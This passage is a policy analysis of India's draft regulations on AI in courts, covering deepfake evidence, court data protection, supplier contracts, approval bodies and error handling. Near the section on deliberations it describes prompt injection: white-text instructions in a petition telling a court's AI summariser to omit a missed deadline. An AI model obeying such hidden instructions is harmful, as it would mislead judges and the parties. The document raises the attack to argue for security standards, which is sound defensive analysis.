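Only 18 of the 116 flags, or about 16%, are correct. A judge who heard that the detector was "90% accurate" might conclude that a flagged recording was 90% likely to be fake, when it is far more likely to be genuine. The two fakes the detector missed would also have clean reports, which could make them more persuasive than if nobody had tested them.

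The odds show what a flag is worth. This detector flags fakes nine times as often as genuine recordings (90% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds that a recording is fake by nine:

odds after a flag = odds before × 0.9/0.1

With one fake for every 49 genuine recordings, a flag raises the odds that a recording is fake from 1:49 to 9:49. If other evidence, such as a record of the supposed speaker being on a flight at the time, had already made the odds even, the same flag would raise them to 9:1, or a 90% probability.

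A court would therefore get more useful results by testing only recordings that somebody has challenged for a good reason. If parties challenged 100 of the 1,000 recordings and ten of those were fake, the detector would flag nine fakes and nine genuine recordings, so half of its flags would be right. But nobody would test the other ten fakes, some of which might be used against a party without a lawyer.

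### What a verification authority could add

Regulation 44 would require the Appropriate Authority to set up an AI Content Verification Authority, which would run and update the standards, tools and protocols for checking generative AI content. The regulation does not specify who would staff it, how long a check could take, who would pay or whether a party could cross-examine the analyst. Each High Court's AI Committee is its own Appropriate Authority, so India could have 25 or more of these bodies, although the draft calls them "centralised".

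Other parts of the draft would limit how the authority could use a detector. Under regulation 20(1)(b), a detector's flag alone could not settle whether a recording is genuine, which is sensible given the numbers above. The ban on unexplainable AI in regulation 20(1)(e) is more of a problem because it would rule out many detectors. Regulation 19(1)(h) permits authenticity checks only "in administrative processes", so testing a recording for a trial would need separate approval.

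National Law University, Jodhpur argues that the authority as drafted relies too much on detection, which "loses the arms race against generation". The university wants the authority to focus on *provenance*, the record of where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Under the C2PA standard, for example, a camera attaches a digital signature when it takes a picture, and editing software adds a signed entry for each change. Anyone can check whether the file still matches its history. The university would keep detection as a fallback, and would require stronger proof for a file that fails the provenance check rather than automatically exclude it.

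Signatures are a better long-term approach because they do not become less reliable each time somebody releases a better voice cloner. For now, most phones in India do not sign their recordings, and messaging apps often strip signatures from the files people send. If a missing signature counted as a failure, the heavier burden would fall on a tenant with a cheap phone and a genuine recording of a landlord's threats. The authority should distinguish a signature that does not match the file, which is suspicious, from a missing signature, which is normal. Even a valid signature does not prove that the events in a recording are real, since someone can use a camera that signs its recordings to film a deepfake on a screen.

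The authority would be most useful as a laboratory for disputed recordings. It could help a court obtain the original phone, the service provider's logs and any other recordings of the same event, which a litigant usually cannot get without an order. It could also test detectors on compressed WhatsApp audio in Indian languages and publish the error rates. Regulation 3(1)(y) seems to require the authority to check all AI-generated content before it is filed, including AI-drafted petitions. That would leave it much less time for this work.

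### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

As deepfakes become more familiar, it becomes easier to deny that a real recording is genuine, which lawyers call the *liar's dividend*. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes new guidance that warns Canadian judges about both deepfakes and the liar's dividend. Under the guidance, judges should not accept a claim that evidence is synthetic merely because the technology exists, but they should not dismiss the claim without considering it either. One of its examples is *R. v. Medow* (2025), in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

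Indian courts have begun to face such claims. In *Nirmaan Malhotra v. Tushita Kaul* (2024), a husband resisting maintenance payments relied on photographs that he said showed his wife's adultery. The Delhi High Court was not sure that she was the woman in them, observed that "we are living in the era of deepfakes", and left him to prove the photographs in the family court. The court was right not to take them at face value, but it had no specific sign that AI had been used to make them. If the existence of deepfakes were always enough to cast doubt on a photograph, every genuine photograph could be challenged in the same way.

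Disputes over audio have been harder to resolve. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of Tamil Nadu, said that leaked recordings that embarrassed his party were AI fabrications. The news site Rest of World asked specialists to test two clips. They considered one authentic and could not reach a firm conclusion on the other.

The Supreme Court has dealt at greater length with leaked recordings that allegedly implicate N. Biren Singh, then chief minister of Manipur, in the state's ethnic violence. The state government called the recordings doctored, a claim that does not depend on AI having been used. A private laboratory put the probability that the voice was Singh's at 93%. In November 2025 the National Forensic Sciences University reported signs of tampering and found the clips unfit for voice comparison. The Court later ordered a test of the full recording. A finding of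 tampering does not prove that the speaker never said the words, because an edited clip may still contain a real voice.

The draft has no rule on how much evidence a party needs before challenging a recording as AI-made. This favours the party that can better afford to argue the point. If a husband claims that his wife's recording of his threats is a deepfake, the claim costs him nothing, but she may not have the money for a forensic expert to rebut it.

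### The proposed American rules

An American committee has drafted an answer to this problem. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) describes a possible Rule 901(c) for the federal courts, which would work in two steps:

1. The party who calls an item a deepfake must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that AI fabricated it.
2. The party who offered the item must then show that it is more likely than not to be genuine.

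The second step is harder to meet than the usual test. Under the usual test, according to the law firm Baker Botts, a party can get an item admitted with enough evidence to support a finding that it is authentic, even if the judge is not persuaded. The first step protects genuine evidence from unsupported accusations, but it could be unfair to an accused person who knows that a recording is false and cannot examine the police's copy. An Indian version should therefore let the accused ask for the original file and device first.

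The rule would also work differently in India, where the trial judge decides both whether to admit a recording and whether to believe it. In an American jury trial, the judge can keep a recording from the jury, but an Indian judge who excludes one cannot easily forget it. The two steps would therefore be useful mainly for settling who has to prove what.

The same committee treats openly AI-made evidence as a separate problem. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that an AI tool's faults may lie deep inside the program and that nobody can cross-examine it. American courts already test the reliability of an expert's methods, but a party might avoid that test by having a witness who merely "pressed the button" present the output. Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by requiring the party to show that the output helps decide the case, rests on sufficient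 data and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts. Under the revised text, the party would ordinarily need an expert to show this and would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

India's regulation 20(1)(h) would require a party only to disclose that a facial match came from AI. Rule 707 would require proof that the matching software works, which would cost more but be much more useful to someone the software has wrongly identified. Furman reports that public comments on Rule 707 were mixed. Some respondents thought there was not yet a problem to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and others replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

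Neither rule is in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance Rule 707 and left deepfakes for its next meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee kept a draft of Rule 901(c) ready in 2025 so that it could act quickly if deepfakes became a problem, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee planned an October 2026 symposium on whether either rule is necessary. The latest account, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

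IBTimes UK notes that few cases of deepfake evidence have come to light. This is a weak reason for waiting, because successful forgeries go undetected. The committee that writes the federal rules learned of the Texas fabrication only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response.

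## Confidential court data and private AI suppliers

Most AI tools that could help a court, such as those that transcribe testimony or test disputed recordings, need access to its files. These files contain medical reports, bank statements and witnesses' home addresses, and the tools often run on a private company's computers. The Supreme Court of India's draft limits what courts may do with the data, mainly in regulations 10, 11 and 48. Regulation 46 sets terms for every contract with a private supplier.

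These rules protect three interests. Parties and witnesses want privacy. Judges need to keep their deliberations secret, because a litigant who learned which way a judge was leaning could exploit it. The court itself needs control over its records, including who may copy them and what a company may build from them. A step that protects one interest can harm another. For example, moving case files from an American company's cloud to Indian government servers gives India more control over them, but the government is a party to a large share of Indian litigation and has an obvious interest in seeing a judge's draft.

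### Which data and which systems

"Court data" means any data that a court generates or possesses, including administrative records such as electricity bills. "Sensitive judicial data" covers information that identifies parties, witnesses or lawyers, and other case information whose unauthorised disclosure may cause harm. It is unclear whether the harm condition also applies to identifying information. If not, a lawyer's name in a published cause list is sensitive judicial data, and regulation 10 gives it "the highest standard of protection".

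The Data Security Council of India (DSCI), an industry body, objects that the definition treats sealed documents and public case information alike. Courts could protect ordinary material more than necessary while leaving dangerous material without enough protection. DSCI proposes tiers based on the harm that disclosure could do, and would at least separate public case information from data about victims of crimes against women and children. It adds that sensitivity changes with time. A draft judgment, for instance, is secret until the judge pronounces it, and then becomes public.

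Mishra and colleagues would replace the term with "sensitive personal data or information", which section 43A of the Information Technology Act already uses. That would be a mistake, because the existing term covers things like passwords, bank details and health records, but not a witness's address or a sealed document. Parliament has also decided to delete section 43A when the main part of the new data protection Act starts in May 2027.

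An "external system" is any server, software platform or network that the court or the Appropriate Authority does not own, manage or directly control. National Law University, Jodhpur points out that this probably includes the National Informatics Centre, which builds many of the courts' own tools, and MeghRaj, the central government's cloud. The university considers requiring written authorisation for each transfer to them unworkable. It would exempt transfers to both, and transfers between courts, subject to conditions such as a data-sharing agreement for MeghRaj.

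If the committee exempted the Centre from regulation 48(1), neither that regulation nor regulation 46 would control what the Centre did with case files. Regulation 46 prescribes contract terms only for private entities, and the draft's definition of a private entity excludes government bodies. Regulation 48(1) does not require a separate authorisation for each transfer, so a High Court could issue a standing authorisation, with conditions, for routine transfers to the Centre.

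### Limits on using and moving the data

Regulation 11 confines each AI System to its approved purposes. If a court approved a program to transcribe testimony and later wanted to use the stored audio to measure how long each judge sat, it would need a separate approval with written reasons. Under the data minimisation rule in Regulation 48(3), courts should prefer a system that does the same job with less personal data. A citation checker, for example, needs a petition's list of authorities but not the client's medical history. The preference helps only where two systems achieve the same result, so it offers little protection when a program summarises a bail file, because the program has to read the whole file.

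The Appropriate Authority must give written authorisation before sensitive judicial data goes to an external system. The draft sets no criteria for this decision and, unlike in regulation 11, does not require reasons. It also does not limit how long an authorisation lasts or require anyone to tell the people named in the files. A single authorisation could therefore let a supplier receive every bail file in a state for five years, provided that the "appropriate" safeguards in regulation 48(2) were in place. An advocate writing in The Week recalls that courts adopted online hearings quickly during the pandemic, often in an ad hoc way, without clear rules on data. SFLC.in considers the draft's safeguards for sensitive judicial data inadequate.

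Training raises a different problem from everyday use, because a model can retain information from a file after the court deletes it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early language model, to reproduce names, phone numbers and email addresses from its training data. Regulation 20(1)(a) requires the Appropriate Authority's approval before anyone trains, tests or refines an AI System on personal data, and regulation 48(4) requires anonymisation first.

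The draft defines anonymisation as irreversible, but regulation 48(4) requires it only as far as is technically feasible "without compromising the utility of the data". A developer can strip names from judgments and still train a research tool on them. In recordings used to train speech recognition, though, the voice identifies the witness, and distorting it would spoil the recording for training. Regulation 48(4) would therefore permit developers to train on identifiable voices.

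Mishra and colleagues warn that people can often re-identify anonymised data, and want legal consequences for doing so. Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist, estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and postcode were enough to identify 87% of Americans. If an Indian judgment mentioned a schoolteacher attacked on a certain date in a small village, everyone there would know who she was.

The responses to the consultation disagree on whether to allow AI models to be trained on court data. Mishra and colleagues would ban training any externally developed or supplier-operated model on judicial data, anonymised or not, until the judiciary has a full data policy. That policy would cover ownership, retention and reuse, and the interests of litigants and witnesses. Reddy wants a process with a fixed deadline for approving fine-tuning (further training on specialised material) on anonymised court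 data, because this improves the tools.

Reddy's argument is strongest for languages with little recorded speech available. Software trained on testimony in Garo is more likely to transcribe a Garo speaker accurately. The committee could allow such training if it takes place on the court's own servers and the resulting model stays there. That would address much of the concern about suppliers, but not the objection that witnesses testified for a trial and never agreed to help develop software.

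### Secret deliberations and hostile documents

Regulation 20(1)(i) bans any use of AI that "may compromise" the confidentiality of judicial deliberations. A judge's prompts can reveal more than a draft order does. For example, someone who reads the prompt "write reasons for rejecting the alibi" knows the likely result before the parties do. On a strict reading, a court would break the rule by using any tool whose supplier could read stored prompts, even if the supplier never read them.

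A log of a judge's instructions to the software can help show who really made a decision. The ban also makes it harder to keep such a log, because the log would be a record of deliberations. The court could encrypt the log, keep the key from the supplier and open it only on a higher court's order.

Regulation 15 requires layered and continuously updated cyber security in proportion to the sensitivity of the data. DSCI argues that the draft's definition of cyber security, taken from the Information Technology Act, covers threats to computers and networks but not attacks on the AI model itself. One such attack is *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a litigant could add white text to a white page of a petition, telling the court's software to leave a missed deadline out of its summary. The registry would accept the petition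 in the normal way, so the litigant wouldn't need to break into any system. DSCI wants the Apex Body to issue a security standard that covers these attacks.

### What the data protection Act adds

Regulation 47 requires AI Systems in courts to comply with the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, India's first general law on digital personal data, but the Act exempts much of what courts do.

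Section 17(1)(b), reproduced in ICAI's *Section 17. Exemptions*, exempts a court or tribunal from all but two of the Act's general obligations when it needs to process personal data for a judicial function. The court is still responsible for its own and its suppliers' compliance, under section 8(1), and must still take reasonable security measures, under section 8(5). It does not need consent, and people lose their rights under the Act to see, correct or erase their data. The section that lets the government restrict transfers abroad does not apply either, so any restriction on sending case files to a foreign server has to come from the draft rules.

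If hackers steal witnesses' addresses from a supplier, section 8(6) would normally require the organisation responsible to tell each person affected, but the exemption removes that duty for judicial work. Regulation 46(6) requires the supplier to report the breach only to the Appropriate Authority, so a witness in danger might never hear of it. The committee should add a duty to warn the people affected.

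Regulation 47 does not cancel the exemption, because a court that relies on section 17 is complying with the Act. The regulation matters more for training AI models, which is hard to describe as "necessary" for a judicial function because a judge can decide a case without training a model on the file. Without the exemption, a court would need consent or one of the Act's other permitted grounds. A prisoner who needs bail could hardly give free consent. A High Court might rely instead on the ground for functions that the State performs under a law, but Indian judges have long disagreed about when a court counts as "the State".

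*The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023) excludes personal data that somebody has made public under a legal obligation. A developer could therefore probably train on judgments from a court's website without infringing the Act, but not on unpublished witness statements from the same cases. A supplier that used confidential files for its own products would be deciding the purpose of the processing, so the Act would treat it as responsible in its own right and the courts' exemption would not protect it.

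According to India Code, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act's definitions and the provisions setting up the Data Protection Board took effect on 13 November 2025. Registration of consent managers, who help people give or withdraw consent, follows a year later. The main duties and the exemptions begin on 13 May 2027, eighteen months after the first date. Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Regulatory Alert Enforcement of DPDP Act and Notification of DPDP Rules* (2025) gives 14 May because it counts from 14 November. Chambers' *India's digital personal data protection regime takes effect* mentions reports that the government might shorten the timetable for certain companies.

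A High Court that adopted the Draft Regulations before May 2027 would therefore require compliance with duties not yet in force. Once those duties take effect, people harmed by a leak would lose one remedy, the right under Section 43A to seek compensation from a company that handles sensitive personal data negligently. The new Act allows fines of up to 250 crore rupees (2.5 billion) for poor security, but the money goes to the government.

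### The terms for private suppliers

Suppliers would need the Appropriate Authority's written approval, and regulation 46(4) lists twelve subjects their contracts must cover. The table gives the terms most likely to determine whether a large AI developer would sign, with a rough estimate of how it would respond.

| Term | Likely response |
|---|---|
| No use of court data outside the contract, and no retraining on it without the AI Committee's written approval | Easy to accept, since large developers already offer business customers similar terms |
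| Hosting on court premises or a "sovereign cloud" for sensitive judicial data | Possible for some, but others keep their best models on their own or partners' servers |
| Complete technical documentation of the model's architecture and training data | Refusal, at least for the leading closed models |
| Indemnity for the court against harm from defects | Negotiable, usually with a cap |
| Court ownership of tools developed with court data, or a permanent free licence to them | Acceptable for the part built for the court, but not for the underlying model |

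The documentation term is the hardest to meet because developers treat their training data as a trade secret. The European Union requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of theirs, but a summary would fall short of "complete" documentation. DSCI argues that courts should instead ask for a system's purpose, capabilities, limits and known failures, in a form they can verify. For a transcription program, error rates on Indian courtroom recordings would be more useful than a description of its architecture. Information on training data still helps a court check for bias, so the committee should not drop that requirement altogether.

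Another obstacle is Regulation 14(2), which bans AI trained on unlawfully collected data. National Law University, Jodhpur notes that developers train large models on huge amounts of web material and cannot verify the legal status of every source. In 2024, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court over the use of its articles in training. A ruling that such use was unlawful could force courts to stop using an approved tool. The university suggests applying the strict ban only to data collected for a court's own system, and judging general models by the developer's testing, copyright clearances and disclosures.

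The draft does not define "sovereign cloud", which could mean a data centre in India, an Indian-owned company or government ownership. The difference matters because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, lets American authorities use a warrant to obtain data controlled by a company under their jurisdiction, even if the company stores it abroad. A Mumbai data centre run by an American company might therefore meet a rule about location without giving the court full control of its data. LiveLaw reports that SCAORA, responding to the draft, wants court data to stay on sovereign infrastructure because foreign technology companies control much of the AI that processes it.

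DSCI calls location a proxy for security and would rather require data ownership, auditable access, strong encryption and control of the keys. India's software industry set up DSCI, and some of DSCI's members could bid for this work. Its point is still sound, because a badly run server in a courthouse can be less safe than a well-run one elsewhere. Encryption has limits, however. Most AI models must process readable text, which the supplier's staff or software may still be able to access while the model is working.

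Suppliers must also provide explainability documents for "High-Risk AI Tools". The draft does not define that term, so a company bidding to supply a tool that ranks bail applications would not know whether it had to provide them.

The indemnity would protect courts more than litigants. It covers the court against claims over defective software but, as DSCI notes, does not cover individual officers, who may be blamed for errors they could not reasonably detect. A supplier could also argue that an occasional hallucination is a known limitation, not a defect. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, in *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India's Draft Regulations*, object that the draft leaves liability to commercial negotiation when the law should settle it. Their concern is justified, because Indian law generally does not let someone enforce a contract they did not sign. A litigant who lost a case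 because of a faulty translation could have no claim under the contract, even though it makes the supplier liable for such errors.

Reddy's main worry is that the ownership terms in regulation 46(9), combined with the limits on retraining, will deter capable suppliers. The ban on exclusive rights is narrower than he suggests, because it applies only to tools developed "primarily" with judicial data or public resources. A general model adapted with a few thousand judgments would not be covered. But the same regulation gives the court ownership or a permanent licence whenever a tool is developed "using" court data, which could include the adapted model. Reddy proposes that the public own tools built on court data, while courts take a licence to use the supplier's underlying model. The licence would also have to include a working copy of the model, because otherwise the supplier could cut off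 access by switching off the only server that runs it.

### If the large developers refuse

Courts could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That would solve the hosting problem and keep prompts away from the developer. But the developer would have no contract with the court and may not have published its training data. A small Indian company that installed the model could sign the indemnity, but might be unable to pay if the software damaged hundreds of cases.

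Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R favour public development of court AI through the National Informatics Centre, universities and publicly funded institutes. They fear "corporate capture", in which judges still decide cases but depend on companies for research, translation and case management. Public ownership would reduce that dependence but require money and skilled staff, and Reddy doubts that the judiciary has the capacity. A court that relied on the Centre would still need to protect its deliberations from the executive.

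A third possibility is that Chief Justices relax the terms one contract at a time, which regulation 56 allows if they record their reasons. The largest developers would be best placed to obtain these exceptions, and the draft does not require courts to publish them. It would be fairer to ask every supplier for documentation it can realistically provide, and to publish one standard contract for all High Courts. Negotiating it jointly would also give the 25 High Courts more bargaining power.

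If approved tools are poor or arrive late, judges may use public chatbots instead. Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R cite a 2024 UNESCO survey in which 44% of responding judges and other court personnel had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, while only 9% had received any training or information on AI.

### A witness statement in a public chatbot

Suppose a trial judge is working at home on an assault case. The judge pastes a witness's statement, including her name and village, into the free version of a public chatbot and asks whether the statement contradicts what she told the police.

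The judge has broken regulation 19, because the High Court never approved the chatbot in writing. The judge has also broken regulation 48(1), because the statement identifies a witness, the company's servers are an external system, and nobody authorised the transfer. This is a breach even if nobody at the company reads the text. Justice Chitkara's general question to ChatGPT about bail law in 2023 would not have raised this problem, because it did not disclose a witness's identity or evidence.

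Removing the witness's name first would be in the spirit of data minimisation, but it might not prevent the breach. If the village and the events still identified her, the statement would remain sensitive judicial data.

Whether the judge has violated regulation 20(1)(a) may depend on the chatbot's training setting. Some free chatbots train on conversations unless the user opts out. If this one does, the company may train on her statement without the approval the regulation requires. But the company has no contract with the court and the draft does not bind it, so the High Court would have to hold the judge responsible for training that the company carried out. The court would also struggle to prove that the training happened.

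Whether a prompt breaches Regulation 20(1)(i) depends more on its wording. A request to list differences between two statements reveals little about the judge's view, while "I don't believe her, find me reasons" reveals the likely finding. Asking the chatbot to decide whether she is lying would probably also break the separate ban on using AI to assess credibility.

None of the protections in regulation 46 would help, because there is no contract to forbid reuse or require the company to report a leak. The judge could delete the conversation but might not be able to make sure the company deleted its copy. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order stayed in force for several months.

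The data protection Act might give the witness slightly more protection after May 2027. Pasting her statement into an unapproved chatbot was hardly necessary for deciding the case, so the section 17 exemption should not apply. The court would then arguably have to notify her and the Data Protection Board of a breach. She could not use the draft's own complaint procedure, because regulation 52 is open only to a "party to a proceeding" and she is a witness.

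The Punjab and Haryana High Court's circular against chatbots is easier to understand than six overlapping regulations. According to The Week, the court regards putting sensitive case information into public AI models as a violation of privacy and confidentiality. The article adds that the data protection Act had yet to come into force. In June 2026 that was true of the Act's main duties, but some of its other provisions were already in force. The circular is no easier to enforce than the regulations when judges can use chatbots on their phones. An approved tool on the court's own servers would make them much less tempted to do so.

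The defence lawyer has a copy of the same statement and could paste it into the same chatbot. Regulation 48(1) bans the transfer without specifying who the ban applies to, but regulation 2 limits the draft to the functions of courts. If the ban covered lawyers, they would also need written authorisation to use AI on their own case files, unless they owned or rented a server that the court controlled. Lawyers' professional duties protect their clients' secrets much more clearly than those of an opposing witness. The committee could close this gap with a short rule that bars anyone from putting a witness's identifying details into a public AI tool.

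## Who would approve, audit and correct the systems

Under the Supreme Court of India's draft, every AI tool in a court would need approval before use and an audit at least once a year, and its errors would be recorded in a database. The committee proposes new bodies for this work, most of them led by judges.

### The proposed bodies

| Body | Members | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Apex Body | Six judges and at least six others | Sets national minimum standards, approves AI Systems |
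| Judicial Committee | Judicial officers, registry staff, others | Develops tools that assist adjudication |
| Technical Committee | AI researchers, computer and data scientists | Follows new technology and its risks |
| Committee on Infrastructure and Finance | Experts in technology, procurement and finance | Oversees equipment and budgets |
| Case and Data Management Committee | Judicial officers, registry staff, data experts | Develops tools for adjudication and research that work with existing court systems |
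| Cyber Security Committee | Security experts, including government officers | Monitors and advises on security |
| Centre of Research and Excellence on AI (CoRE-AI) | Judges, lawyers, academics, technical experts | Researches and evaluates tools for the Apex Body |
| AI Committee, one for the Supreme Court and each High Court | At least three judges and a senior member of the Secretariat | Approves and oversees tools in its jurisdiction |
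| AI Secretariat, one for each AI Committee | Officers and experts, led by an officer of district judge rank | Records incidents, designs training, clears some administrative tools |

The Apex Body would have at least 12 members, and the Chief Justice of India would nominate all but two of them. The exceptions are an official from the information technology ministry and the professor who heads the AI field at the National Judicial Academy in Bhopal. The Chief Justice would also decide how long the outside experts serve and how to remove them. Mishra and colleagues want the regulations themselves to set members' tenure and qualifications and to include rules on conflicts of interest. Regulation 22 describes the body as "full-time", but its six judges would presumably still hear cases.

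The first five committees under the Apex Body only make recommendations. If the Technical Committee supported a tool and the Cyber Security Committee opposed it, the Apex Body would decide. National Law University, Jodhpur, points out that the Apex Body would not have to give reasons. Regulation 24 lets the Apex Body "act upon" CoRE-AI's reports but does not require it to respond to them.

The draft is unclear about who approves a tool at the Supreme Court. The definition of Appropriate Authority names the Apex Body, but regulation 33 gives the Supreme Court an AI Committee that can also approve tools. The Apex Body's power to approve tools is not limited to the Supreme Court, so a supplier to a High Court may not know whether it needs one approval or two.

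### A transcription tool seeks approval

Suppose a company offers a High Court in a Hindi-speaking state a program that transcribes witness testimony in the district courts. Regulation 35 requires a Technical and Ethical Impact Assessment before approval. The assessment must cover the program's purpose and design, its training data, the risks of bias and error, security, explainability, and what happens if it harms someone.

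Regulation 35 does not specify who writes the assessment. The company would probably write at least the first version because it knows the program best, but it also wants the contract. National Law University, Jodhpur proposes that CoRE-AI or an outside panel review the assessments of high-risk systems. The Appropriate Authority would have six months to prescribe a standard format, but the draft does not specify whether approvals must wait for it.

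More seriously, the assessment has no pass mark. The company must evaluate the risk of error, but the AI Committee could approve a program that gets one word in five wrong. The university suggests that CoRE-AI maintain standard tests based on Indian law and languages, and that the Apex Body set minimum scores for each level of risk.

Regulation 36 lets the authority order Controlled Environment Testing, in which the program runs in isolation and no court relies on its output. The High Court could run the program on recordings of past hearings and compare the results with correct transcripts. Mishra and colleagues see a contradiction, because a test that cannot affect real proceedings will not show how a program performs in them. They are partly right, since testing on recordings would reveal most transcription errors but not whether a tired officer would notice them.

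The test is optional, and a short one can miss a rare error. The Hindi words for seven (*saat*) and sixty (*saath*) sound alike. Suppose witnesses say "seven" three times an hour and the program writes "sixty" one time in 100. A 20-hour test would include 60 uses of the word and have about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of missing the error. A 100-hour test would reduce that chance to about 5%. National Law University, Jodhpur would make testing compulsory for high-risk uses, which should include any program that records evidence.

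The AI Committee then decides. It must meet at least every three months but has no deadline for a decision. The Chartered Accountants Association, Surat (CAAS) proposes a limit of 90 days from a complete application, with written reasons for any extension. That seems reasonable, as long as a missed deadline does not count as approval.

If the committee approves the program, it goes into the AI Register with its purpose, supplier and any conditions, and its audits and incidents are added later. Chambers says the Secretariat keeps the register, but regulation 37 assigns it to "each Court". Since the draft's definition of a court includes every trial court, thousands of courts would have to keep one. A single register for each High Court would be easier to maintain and search. Public access is subject to data protection, confidentiality and security, so a cautious court could publish very little.

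The register would not have to record which version of the program the committee approved. SFLC.in criticises the lack of a specific provision for reviewing updates. National Law University, Jodhpur observes that suppliers may update cloud software weekly, which makes a yearly audit a poor check. It proposes that any material update cancel the approval until the Secretariat reassesses the program through the fast route for administrative tools. The fast route would not work here because it excludes tools that affect adjudication. A better rule would require the company to announce each update and run it on a fixed set of test recordings before any courtroom uses it.

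### The fast route for administrative tools

The Secretariat can itself approve a tool that meets three conditions. The tool must serve only administrative purposes that do not involve the parties' personal data, it must not affect adjudicatory functions, and it must be "functionally similar" to a tool that the Appropriate Authority has already approved. The draft joins all three conditions with "and", although National Law University, Jodhpur treats the last as an alternative to the first.

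The fast route appears in regulation 34(4) and again, almost word for word, in regulation 46(7). Only regulation 46(7) sets a deadline, of 30 days. Regulation 46 covers private suppliers, so a tool from the National Informatics Centre might have no deadline. Each version also requires its own register of approved tools. The committee could delete one of the two versions.

The transcription program would not qualify for quick approval, since the draft classes the recording of evidence as an adjudicatory function. Few other tools would qualify either. A program that prepares summonses or cause lists would be ruled out because it needs the parties' names, which are personal data. Software that allocates courtrooms or formats blank forms would qualify, and a quick decision on such tools does little harm.

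The similarity test is weak because it compares what tools do, not how well they do it. Two programs that allocate courtrooms are functionally similar even if one regularly double-books rooms. The Secretariat could not, however, use its own approvals as precedents, because the comparison must be with a tool that the Appropriate Authority approved.

### An error in a witness's answer

Suppose the High Court approves the transcription program after a short test. In a robbery trial, a tea seller testifies that the accused left his stall for *saat* (seven) minutes. The shop that was robbed is a 20-minute walk away. The program writes *saath* (sixty), and the Designated Officer certifies the transcript without replaying the recording. The trial judge is then transferred, and a new judge reads that the accused was away for an hour and convicts him. His legal aid lawyer finds the mistake while preparing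 the appeal.

The error is an AI Incident, which the draft defines to include an erroneous output that harms someone. Under regulation 39(3), the officer who supervises the program must immediately report the error to the Secretariat. That officer may also have certified the transcript, and would then be reporting their own failure. The lawyer has no duty to report the error and no special channel for doing so. National Law University, Jodhpur has proposed an online complaint portal, with deadlines and published statistics, that would provide such a channel.

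Training might also help. Regulation 49 requires it for judges, court staff and advocates who have to use or interact with court AI, and the courses must explain how to report incidents and use the complaint procedures. The requirement does not cover litigants. The university suggests giving them plain-language guides in several languages, which would cost little.

The Secretariat must record the incident, begin "remedial measures without delay" and inform the AI Committee. It must also pass the lessons to the Apex Body and the other 24 High Courts, and regulation 50 would preserve them in a collection of best practices. The rules would not require anyone to tell the accused about the error or to look for the same mistake in other cases. The Secretariat could check other cases by searching every transcript for *saath* and comparing those passages with the recordings, which might take a few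 days and could free somebody else.

The draft does not require courts to keep the recordings, and its data minimisation rule might encourage them to delete the audio once an officer has certified the transcript. Without the audio, nobody could prove what the tea seller said. The committee should require courts to keep recordings until the last appeal is over.

National Law University, Jodhpur also wants incidents sorted by severity, with faster responses to those that affect liberty or judicial decisions. Under the current wording, a wrong number in a robbery trial could be treated the same way as a wrong room number on a notice.

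### Suspension and the fall-back procedure

Regulation 21 expressly lets the AI Committee suspend a system, but only after a breach of the prohibitions in regulation 20. It does not specify who must report the breach or set a deadline for the inquiry, and the system may keep running in the meantime. For an ordinary error, the committee would have to use its general power to "direct remedial measures" under regulation 33, which probably includes suspension. It is less clear whether the Secretariat could suspend a system on its own, and the committee might not meet for another three months.

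National Law University, Jodhpur, points out that the Apex Body has no express power to suspend or withdraw approval. If the same program were failing in six states, each High Court would have to act separately. The university proposes that the Apex Body be able to order an immediate suspension where there is evidence of serious risk, and that any system that breaches regulation 20 be suspended until the inquiry ends. Automatic suspension makes sense once somebody has confirmed the fault, but if an allegation alone were enough, one litigant could stop transcription across a state.

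When a tool fails or the court suspends it, regulation 42 requires the Secretariat to start the fall-back procedure and notify the AI Committee within 24 hours. For this program, the fall-back would be a stenographer. A High Court that bought the program because it was short of stenographers may have few to call on, so the periodic tests required by regulation 42 should include a day of hearings without the program. The duty to have a procedure applies to "every High Court" but not the Supreme Court, probably by accident.

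### What the convicted man could do

Regulation 52 lets a party harmed by a prohibited use of an AI System apply to the court that used it, and the court may make any order it thinks appropriate. Transcription is a permitted use, so on a natural reading the convicted man could not apply.

CAAS argues that permitted tools will cause most of the injuries. Its examples are a misheard deposition, a translation that reverses a finding, and a defect checker that rejects a filing on the last day allowed. It proposes extending regulation 52 to every AI Incident and requiring courts to decide applications within a set time.

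Other provisions cover a wider range of grievances than regulation 52(1), but they are weaker. The Apex Body may hear grievances about any use of AI, but it can only recommend action. Under regulation 52(2), a High Court may, but need not, create procedures for any grievance "arising from the use of AI".

Regulation 53 partly answers this by preserving every remedy that other laws provide. The convicted man can appeal and ask the higher court to listen to the recording. CAAS objects that ordinary remedies require time, money and travel from a small litigant. That is true, but in this case only an appeal could change the result, because Indian criminal procedure generally bars a court from altering a judgment it has signed, except to correct clerical or arithmetical errors, and other laws prevail over the draft. A wider regulation 52 would be most useful before judgment, when the trial judge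 could still correct the transcript or recall the tea seller.

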